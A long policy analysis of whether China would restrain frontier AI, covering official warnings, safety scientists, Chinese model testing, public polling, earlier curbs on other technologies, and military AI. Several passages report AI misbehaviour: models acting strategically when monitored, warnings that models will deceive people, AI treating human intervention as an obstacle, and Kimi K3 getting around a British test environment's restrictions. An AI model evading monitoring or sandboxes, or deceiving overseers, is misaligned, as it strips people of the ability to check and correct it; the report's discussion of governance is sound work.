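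The warning is one sentence in a long article, after passages on deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks that hit water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and autonomous weapons. The author's proposals are much milder than the warning. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which *Qiushi*'s website published on 27 November, repeats them: drawing safety red lines, leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, and starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. The author complains that technology keeps outpacing governance and wants to close the gap by speeding up governance. The article does not raise the possibility of closing it by slowing the technology.

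Six months earlier, *Qiushi* published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a research academy under the industry ministry. According to Sinocism's translation (*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, 2026), Yu stressed Xi's instruction that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China. The November article adds a danger but does not withdraw that instruction.

### Limits that lower-ranking writers propose

Some people with less authority have gone further. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a cybersecurity centre under the industry ministry, argued in the *Guangming Daily* on 5 November that society does not need an AGI that is "general in capability but out of control in governance". In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), he rejects the plan of building AGI first and adding guardrails later. He says that models can behave strategically when they detect monitoring, and that an attacker needs to find only one path that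 the guardrails miss. He wants safety to be part of the structure, like a load-bearing wall. Fan does not support a pause, because he thinks people who want one worry too much about capability, as do people who chase benchmark records. But if developers had to build in safety this way before deploying AGI, and nobody yet knew how, deployment would be delayed.

Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's internet censorship system, offered four rules at a conference on 20 November. As *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026) reports them, AI may:

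- plan for itself, but not rewrite its final goals;
- improve itself, but not approve its own evolution;
- use resources, but not form a self-expanding loop;
- use tools, but not widen its own permissions.

Fang argues that AI can be dangerous without being conscious. He says that an AI whose goal outweighs its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle. He blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results and can weaken safety limits. Western safety researchers would recognize this diagnosis. His second rule would allow recursive self-improvement if a person approves each step, so it would slow Zhipu's "self-training" only if that person sometimes refused.

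### The scientists who want more

Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and teaches at Renmin University, is the best-known Chinese advocate of restraint. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of quotations compiled by an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, records that he signed the 2023 pause letter and told the UN Security Council that year that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He was still warning of the danger in 2026. 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that he told a forum in Beijing on 4 July that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions for them.

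The *People's Daily* printed a conversation with him about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), on 9 January. China Daily published an English version a month later, *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". This is probably the closest that official media have come to endorsing a slowdown, although the editors added that the views did not necessarily represent those of the paper. The conversation was prompted by an open letter of October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua both signed the letter.

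Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, focuses more on institutions. In a discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he called existing AI agreements fragmented. By October he was more hopeful, and in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) he wrote that global AI governance had moved that year from forming consensus to building institutions.

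These people know their Western counterparts well. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Fang's second rule is similar. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy says its separate dialogue with Brookings has met 14 times since October 2019.

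### A safety institute that mostly faces outward

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It finds that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its prominent members include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

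When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British institute, it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its relationship with the government was unclear, although its leaders credibly claimed official support. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little connection with AI safety and coordinated more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might have been included to represent development interests.

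Singer and colleagues believe the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. People who quote Zeng or Yao as proof of what "China" thinks usually ignore this distinction. The scientists have access to leaders and state newspapers, but they cannot stop a training run.

### What Chinese laboratories publish about danger

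Chinese institutions test models for catastrophic abilities. The most detailed public work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute and a member of CnAISDA. In July 2025 it published tests covering seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found no model beyond its red lines, but it could not rule out that most models had passed a lower warning line for biology and chemistry. Other members of CnAISDA also test models, some for outputs that hurt China's national image and some for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

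Commercial developers have disclosed less. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model alongside a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, but these mostly measured whether the model refused harmful requests, not how much damage it could do if it complied. This is a serious limitation for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. The *South China Morning Post* reported the same month that DeepSeek had also tested privately for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, but DeepSeek did not publish those results. DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 would have filled part of the gap.

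Western companies publish more than Chinese ones, but some still don't publish much. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. DeepSeek and Zhipu got D, as did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Alibaba got D−. American companies therefore also differ from one another in how careful they are.

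Foreign testers have also found problems in Chinese models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This is the kind of behaviour *Qiushi*'s author had in mind, and the public learned about it from the British institute rather than from Chinese regulators.

### What the Chinese public thinks

In polls, the Chinese public is among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. Ipsos, a French polling company, surveyed nearly 24,000 people under 75 online in 32 countries in April and May 2024. In China 83% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39% in the United States. Edelman, an American public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in late 2025. In China 87% said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the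 United States.

Neither question is about slowing down AI, and a person can like a translation app and still want a limit on superintelligence. The only survey directly about slowing down dates from April 2023, when Zeng Yi's research centre asked 566 people in China about the pause letter. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while more than 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model used in public services. The participants chose to answer a survey about AI from a centre that worries about it, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country. Their stronger support for rules than for a pause is roughly in line with the government's position.

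Polling in China has problems that better questions would not solve:

- **Who answers.** Online panels reach city-dwellers, graduates and people with higher incomes more easily than farmers or pensioners. Ipsos itself warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population.
- **Who may ask.** Since 2004, foreign organisations have had to work through licensed Chinese firms and obtain official approval for social surveys, which discourages questions about politics.
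- **Who feels free to answer.** Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in a study published in 2024. When they asked people directly, more than 90% supported the Party. When they hid the question in a list, so that people reported only how many statements they agreed with, support fell to between 50% and 70%.

Approval of AI is much less sensitive than approval of the Party, so caution probably distorts the answers less. But Xi has made AI a national project, and some people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger. Even so, the 44-point gap in the Ipsos poll is too large for caution alone to explain easily. Chinese leaders therefore face little visible public pressure to slow AI down, and one who decided to would have to persuade a public that mostly likes it.

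### Real concern, or diplomacy and control?

Some of the concern is probably real. *Qiushi* is written in Chinese for Party officials, so its message is unlikely to be meant only to charm foreigners. The *Qiushi* article and Fang both describe technical problems unrelated to political speech. The CAC has also begun to act on these problems. In May it issued joint guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions with the user.

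Other evidence favours the cynical reading. Xi gave his speech to foreign guests for the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and combined his warning with a complaint about other countries' security policies. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, observes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while their own companies lagged, and began to stress it as those companies approached the frontier. She thinks credible global leadership now requires them to engage with other countries' fears, and leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". But the timing fits sincere concern equally well, because a government has more reason to fear dangerous models once its own companies can build them.

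The Party's interest in political control is a poor reason to dismiss Chinese warnings about AI, because a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has an obvious reason to fear a machine that nobody can switch off. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to technology to the old needs to save the country from foreign aggression and to keep control of a vast and changing society. The need for control could support restraint on AI, but the need for defence works against it while the United States is ahead. Political control may be the motive most likely to produce restraint, though it may also be the least likely to protect people the Party regards as a threat.

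Western warnings about AI deserve the same suspicion as Chinese ones when no slowdown follows. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk spoke in September about slowing frontier AI development, and Thorbecke called their slogan, "pace the frontier", "incredibly hollow". Their companies have kept training new models, and rules that suit large laboratories could also hurt smaller competitors.

Better evidence would come from decisions that cost China something and that foreigners were not meant to applaud:

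| What to watch | If leaders mainly fear losing control of AI | If they mainly want influence and political control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Compulsory, even for models used only inside a company | Voluntary, while tests of political content stay compulsory | Closer to the second |
| A model with strong hacking skills | Regulators delay it although rivals gain | Regulators delay it only if it embarrasses the Party or leaks technology | Zhipu published one and no regulator stopped it |
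| CnAISDA | Gets staff, computing power and a right to examine models | Keeps sending experts to meetings abroad | Mainly the second when last studied, in 2025 |
| Scientists who want a halt | Officials answer their arguments and fund their work | Their views appear mostly in English or before summits | Mixed; Zeng appeared in the *People's Daily* first |

A delay like the one in the second row would be the most convincing evidence, but Chinese regulators can arrange one privately, so the absence of a public case proves little. Compulsory tests would be easier to observe, because thousands of engineers would have to know the rules to follow them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release. If those tests come, their pass marks will show how much danger Beijing will accept, and their rules will show whether a company that fails must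 stop training or only keep its model off the market.

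## Has China held back other technologies, and for what reasons?

Chinese regulators can delay an AI model without telling anyone, so their treatment of other contested technologies is some of the best public evidence of what the state is willing to give up. Since 2018, China has imprisoned a scientist for editing the genes of babies, cracked down on its largest internet companies and limited how long children can play video games. Over roughly the same period, police in Xinjiang used software to pick people out for detention, and state laboratories altered monkeys in ways that many Western scientists thought wrong.

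### He Jiankui and the edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies, twin girls. While they were embryos, he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5. HIV enters cells through the protein this gene makes, and the girls' father carried the virus. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing his sperm. The risks were also unusual, because the girls could pass the changes on to their children.

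The *People's Daily* website published an article praising the births as a breakthrough, then deleted it. Within a day, 122 scientists, most of them working in China, had signed a letter that called the experiment "crazy". They feared irreversible changes to the human gene pool and were angry about the damage to the reputation of Chinese science, according to the translation in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*. Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) reported in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* that Chinese officials also denounced the experiment and that a hospital linked to it suggested someone had forged its ethical approval.

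Foreign scientists reacted similarly. The organisers of a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong that week said such trials were too risky to permit, and prominent researchers later called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Several American scientists knew of the plan beforehand but did not make it public.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), prosecutors showed that the team had fabricated an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples, and that a third edited baby had been born. The court said the men had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain" and had disrupted "medical order".

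Prosecutors had to charge them with practising medicine without a licence, because no law made it a crime to create an edited baby. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited it, but the Library of Congress (2018) found that they contained no penalties and that the rules on fertility treatment allowed a maximum fine of only 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for a clinic. The legislature then filled the gap:

- **Civil Code, May 2020.** Article 1009 requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and, in the wording given by *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, not to "endanger human health, offend ethics and morals, or harm public interests".
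- **Criminal Law, March 2021.** As Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* explains, a new offence covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal. China Daily gives the maximum sentence as seven years.
- **Ethics guidelines, July 2024.** A national committee called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed", but left open the possibility of trials once scientists have solved the safety problems and society broadly agrees.

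Chinese scientists may still edit human embryos in the laboratory if they have approval, stop within 14 days and never implant them. In 2015, a team at Sun Yat-sen University became the first in the world to edit human embryos, using ones that could not have survived. Many Western scientists objected, but laboratories elsewhere took up similar work within five years (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Editing patients' cells in ways their children don't inherit also stayed legal and became a large industry.

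The record suggests that China's motives were partly moral. China prohibited edited babies 15 years before anyone made one there, so its objection came before the scandal. But the state added serious penalties only after the scandal had embarrassed it. China also gave up very little by banning the practice. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries cited by Zou and colleagues, 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it, so no rival was likely to gain from China's restraint.

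American restraint in this field is no firmer. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing, but private laboratories may edit embryos. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, was working on heritable editing and had looked for countries that might permit it.

### When gene editing is an industry

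Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist in Shanghai, wrote the 2018 letter. He told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*) that He Jiankui had experimented on people "without proving it's safe". In March 2025 Qiu's team gave an experimental gene-editing treatment to a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder that did not threaten her life, and she died a week later.

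Her parents had paid $860,000 towards the work, according to Retraction Watch (2026), which exposed the death jointly with *Science* in July 2026. The hospital had approved the treatment itself, as Chinese rules then allowed, and the consent form did not warn that she might die. Qiu's team published its animal research in *Nature* the following February without mentioning her. Yang (2026) reported in *Chinese scientist faces probe after girl dies ‘after experimental gene therapy’* that the only known penalty before journalists revealed the case was a fine of about 24,000 yuan ($3,500) for the hospital.

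In November Shanghai investigators had Qiu and a colleague dismissed and barred from government research projects for five years. According to Xinhua's report on the findings, some of those involved had taken money and gifts worth 1.06 million yuan (about $155,000) from the family. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, Jane Qiu (2026) reports that several researchers told her Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm in trials. The United States had a similar scandal in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had not told him that monkeys had died after related treatments.

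This branch of gene editing is more like AI than editing babies is, because China wants to lead in it. The government has tightened the rules without stopping the trials. The State Council's 2025 regulation on new biomedical technologies, which took effect in May 2026, limits trials to top hospitals and increases penalties, but also promises fast decisions. *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game*, a paper from Sun Yat-sen University, describes these as "red lines" and "green lights" and reports that approvals are due within 20 working days. The State Council issued the regulation ten months before the girl's death became public, so embarrassment abroad over that case can't explain it.

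### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, regulators stopped Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, from selling shares to the public. It would have been the largest initial share sale in history, at about $37 billion. Ten days before they stopped it, Ma had publicly accused regulators of stifling innovation.

Over the next two years the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, although Covid lockdowns and rising American interest rates caused part of the fall.

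Officials were concerned with financial safety, fairness and political control, and some of these concerns would have been familiar in Brussels or Washington. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left most of the risk with banks. Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites, and parents resented the cost of tutoring. But the pressure came mainly from the top. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to halt Ant's share sale, and the timing suggests that Ma's defiance mattered.

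The European Commission had fined Google more in 2018, €4.3 billion, but Google could fight the decision in court for years while it continued to do business, whereas Chinese companies gave in almost at once.

Beijing eased off when the economy weakened. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies to support the markets, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting of entrepreneurs that also included DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. The crackdown had mostly hit companies that lent money, delivered goods or taught children, while the state kept promoting chips and AI. The crackdown is strong evidence that Xi will let private investors take enormous losses, but weaker evidence that he would give up a technology he considers strategic.

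### One hour of games on a Friday

In August 2021 regulators ruled that under-18s could play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Parents had complained about addiction and poor eyesight, and a state newspaper had just called games "spiritual opium". The record suggests that regulators acted out of both concern for children and the Party's ideas about how young people should spend their time.

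The limit cost the industry little. Minors accounted for only 4.8% of Chinese games revenue at Tencent, the largest games company, in September 2020, and 1.1% a year later. It is less certain whether the rules changed children's habits, since many could borrow an adult's account. David Zendle and colleagues studied a looser limit from 2019, using data on billions of hours of play, and found no credible evidence that it had reduced heavy gaming.

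Regulators were much less firm when restraint became expensive. In December 2023 they proposed rules to limit how games encourage players of all ages to spend money. Tencent, its rival NetEase and other companies lost about $80 billion in market value in a day. Within weeks the official in charge had lost his post and the draft rules had disappeared from the regulator's website.

Western governments have since adopted similar ideas about children. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025.

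### Ernie Bot's five-month wait

Baidu, China's leading search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. At first only people with an invitation code could use it. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the new rules on generative AI took effect, and several other companies opened their own chatbots at about the same time. Baidu said Ernie Bot answered more than 33 million questions on the first day of public access.

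This is the clearest case of China delaying modern AI. The CAC caused most of the delay, mainly because it was concerned about what a chatbot might tell the public. Some of the delay may have been commercial, since companies have their own reasons to limit access to a new and unreliable product. Google also launched its chatbot Bard with a waiting list that March. It released Bard in the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns.

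Baidu lost five and a half months of public use, along with the revenue and feedback that would have come from it. But it let businesses try the system and released a better model in June, so its research did not stop. It also did not lose its home market to an American rival, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The Party could put political control first while giving up little strategically. Nobody asked Baidu to delay training, which would have been a very different sacrifice.

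### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The police app that Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered was part of a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sent officers the names of people to investigate. According to a leaked document published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps.

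Chinese officials say that the camps taught job skills, that the policy prevented terrorism after deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, and that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to several of the companies involved, including the AI developers SenseTime and Megvii. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but Beijing has not admitted that the system was wrong.

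Some officials inside China objected as well. Party documents leaked to the *New York Times* describe Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in Xinjiang and released more than 7,000 detainees. The Party removed him from office and prosecuted him.

In this case, political control was the reason for building AI. The same motive that kept Ernie Bot from the public also sped up the development of surveillance tools. Wanting control gives the Party a reason to restrain only the AI it cannot direct.

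American police have also tried to predict crime. Los Angeles dropped one such program in 2020, and Chicago abandoned a list that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. Critics, auditors and journalists helped to end both, and neither city used its software to send people to detention camps. But an Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that several American companies had sold technology that helped to build China's surveillance system.

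### Experiments on monkeys

In 2014, Chinese laboratories produced the first genome-edited monkeys, and in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the method that made Dolly the sheep. In 2019, scientists in Shanghai announced five clones of a monkey whose genes they had edited to disturb its sleep. The clones showed signs of anxiety and depression. Researchers in Kunming gave 11 monkeys the human version of a gene involved in brain growth. Five survived, and they did better than ordinary monkeys in a test of short-term memory.

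Foreign ethicists objected to the monkeys' suffering and to making them more like people. These objections had little influence on a programme that brought China scientific prestige. Before his disgrace, Qiu Zilong was best known for monkeys with autism-like symptoms. That work made an official list of the country's ten leading scientific advances in 2016, according to 果壳's *一个6岁女孩的悲剧，和一篇删掉了她的《自然》论文* (2026), an article from a Chinese science site.

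Some Western scientists took advantage of China's more permissive environment. A team led from the Salk Institute in California worked in Kunming on monkey embryos containing human cells, and *El País* reported that the team had gone to China to avoid legal obstacles. Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist in Germany, announced in 2020 that he would move to Shanghai after a long campaign against his primate research. American laboratories also use roughly 70,000 primates a year. The main difference is that opponents in the West can make such work slow, costly and unpleasant for researchers, while opponents in China can do little to hinder it.

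### How far the cases carry over to AI

| Case | What China gave up | Who pressed for restraint | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited babies | A medical procedure with little present use | Chinese and foreign scientists | Ethics and scientific reputation |
| Internet companies | Private wealth and some growth | Party leaders and regulators | Control, financial safety and fairness |
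| Children's games | A small share of games revenue | Parents, state media and regulators | Children's welfare and social control |
| Public chatbots, 2023 | Months of public use | The CAC | Control of content |
| Xinjiang policing | Nothing | The UN, foreign governments and a few officials | Control, as a reason to build |
| Primate research | Very little | Mostly foreign scientists and campaigners | Scientific prestige, as a reason to build |

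China held back for ethical reasons when it gave up little by doing so and almost every other country had accepted the same limit. Beijing gave up far more when its own authority was at stake. Moral objections alone did not stop technologies that strengthened the state or put Chinese science ahead.

China has also held back two technologies that mattered to national security. These cases weaken the evidence from the earlier ones that it won't hold back on AI for ethical reasons. In March 2011, five days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant began, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations. It resumed them 19 months later, at first only on the coast. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified a genetically modified rice as safe, but public distrust helped to keep it out of commercial farming for more than a decade. Seed companies didn't receive licences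 to sell modified maize and soybeans until the end of 2023.

China can therefore delay an important technology out of fear of accidents or respect for public opinion. However, slowing its nuclear programme and forgoing a strain of rice did not give the United States power over China, whereas pausing frontier AI might. None of these cases resembles the American renunciation of biological weapons, when the United States gave up a military capability without waiting for its rivals. Public opinion is also less likely to hold back AI, since most Chinese survey respondents are enthusiastic about it.

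A halt to frontier training would be easier to enforce than the ban on edited babies. In the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), Henry Greely of Stanford says that "hundreds, if not thousands" of scientists could have carried out He Jiankui's experiment. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and a lot of electricity, and the Party already watches the companies that do it. The crackdown on Alibaba and Ant strongly suggests that Beijing has the power to stop them.

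Fukushima is probably the best guide to what would make Beijing use that power. The accident was sudden and visible, and Chinese planners could imagine the same thing happening at home. A comparable AI disaster could lead Beijing to suspend new releases within days, and perhaps the largest training runs too. But the nuclear pause ended once officials had reviewed their plants and written new safety plans. A similar AI pause would last until the government felt safe enough to go on, and officials would be under pressure to resume quickly if the United States kept training models.

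## What limits does China accept on military AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for almost every part of warfare, from finding submarines to guiding drones. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. But the ban they describe is so narrow that it wouldn't cover any weapon a military is known to have.

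### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese strategists describe modern warfare in three stages. Mechanised armies depend on vehicles, ships and aircraft, while "informatised" armies depend on networks that connect sensors to weapons. An "intelligentised" (智能化) army adds AI, which sorts sensor data, advises commanders and steers unmanned weapons faster than people could. Some writers also count attacks on an enemy's judgement through deepfakes and propaganda as part of this third stage, and call them warfare in the "cognitive domain".

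Xi Jinping told the Party congress in 2017 that the PLA should move faster towards intelligent warfare, and China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as on the horizon. At the next congress, in 2022, Xi called for "intelligent combat capabilities". The PLA prepares mainly for a war with the United States, and hopes AI will help it find ways around American strengths such as submarines and satellites.

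AI that can advise commanders also appeals to the PLA because the force has not fought a major war since 1979. Its own newspapers have complained for years that many officers cannot judge the situation in a battle or make sound decisions. But the Party insists on absolute control of the army and has reason to distrust weapons that act on their own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about autonomous weapons, while military laboratories continued to study automatic target recognition and fire control.

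### What the PLA has bought

Much of the public evidence comes from the PLA's tenders. CSET found that about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such contracts. Most of the purchases were for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. The estimate is six years old, and it is a minimum because secret contracts do not appear in public tenders.

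CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations between January 2023 and December 2024. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to defence. But among organisations with at least two contracts, newer suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions as a group. Two-thirds of these newer suppliers were founded after 2010.

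The PLA is unusually open in its requests for bids. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American space systems. Others ask for software that recognises people by their walk, recovers deleted data, or makes and detects deepfakes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. It links this work to the September 2025 parade in Beijing, where the army displayed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets.

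Frontier AI companies are part of this market too. DeepSeek's models appeared in a growing number of PLA procurement notices during 2025, even as a purge of senior officers disrupted the procurement system. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour.

These records are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what works, because a unit may ask for a system nobody can build, and a vehicle on parade may be far from ready for battle. The United States is also spending heavily. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, though that figure covers different things from CSET's estimate for 2020.

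### The weapon China would ban

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation to a UN expert group said it wanted a new agreement to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that the ban would have covered only use, leaving countries free to develop, build and stockpile such weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone can still have value. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, and although many of its members kept stocks, these mostly went unused in battle during the Second World War.

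The definition of the weapon is a bigger problem than the exemption for development. China put forward five characteristics in 2018, and *Lawfare*, an American publication on national security law, warned that a ban on weapons with those traits could be symbolic while making other autonomous weapons seem legitimate. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated them with small changes:

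1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. **No way to stop it:** once it has started, nobody can end the operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions and whoever the target.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

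China proposed a treaty to prohibit weapons that have all five, modelled on an existing ban on blinding lasers. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues that requiring all five at once leaves out many systems that China is developing, including some that might fail to tell civilians from soldiers. Existing weapons show how much the definition leaves out:

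| Weapon | What it does | Why it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes decades later | It never learns |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s | Circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it | It attacks one kind of target and does not learn |
| Close-in naval guns, such as China's Type 1130 and America's Phalanx | Track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically | The crew can switch them off |
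| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that UN experts linked to autonomous attacks in Libya in 2020 | Can search for targets and attack them | It looks for set kinds of target, and nobody has shown that it expands its own abilities |

A weapon with all five traits would be easy to give up, because commanders would have little use for something that might kill their own troops and that nobody could call back.

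The paper sets stricter requirements for the weapons it calls "acceptable". People must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. This would be demanding in a war with the United States, because jamming can cut the radio link to a drone, and under the rule China's drones would have to stop attacking whenever they lost contact. The paper also calls for "self-restraint" in research and development, which the 2018 proposal did not restrict. But it lets each country choose its own measures and offers no way to check them.

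China's other papers add little. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI that urged countries to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish". That is unfair to a diplomatic text, but the headline is accurate. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted in November, repeated the principles of "people-centred" AI and AI for good but offered no new limit.

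### Votes, summits and the talks in Geneva

China has usually declined to endorse detailed rules on military AI, though it has seldom been their main opponent. The United States used to support more of them but has recently turned against several.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
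| From February 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI, which Washington wrote | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action from the second summit, in Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI and international peace | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
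| February 2026 | Declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain | Declined | Declined |

Computer Weekly reported that China abstained in 2023. In December 2025, the resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6, with seven abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that only three countries had opposed a similar resolution a year earlier, and that the United States was not one of them. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

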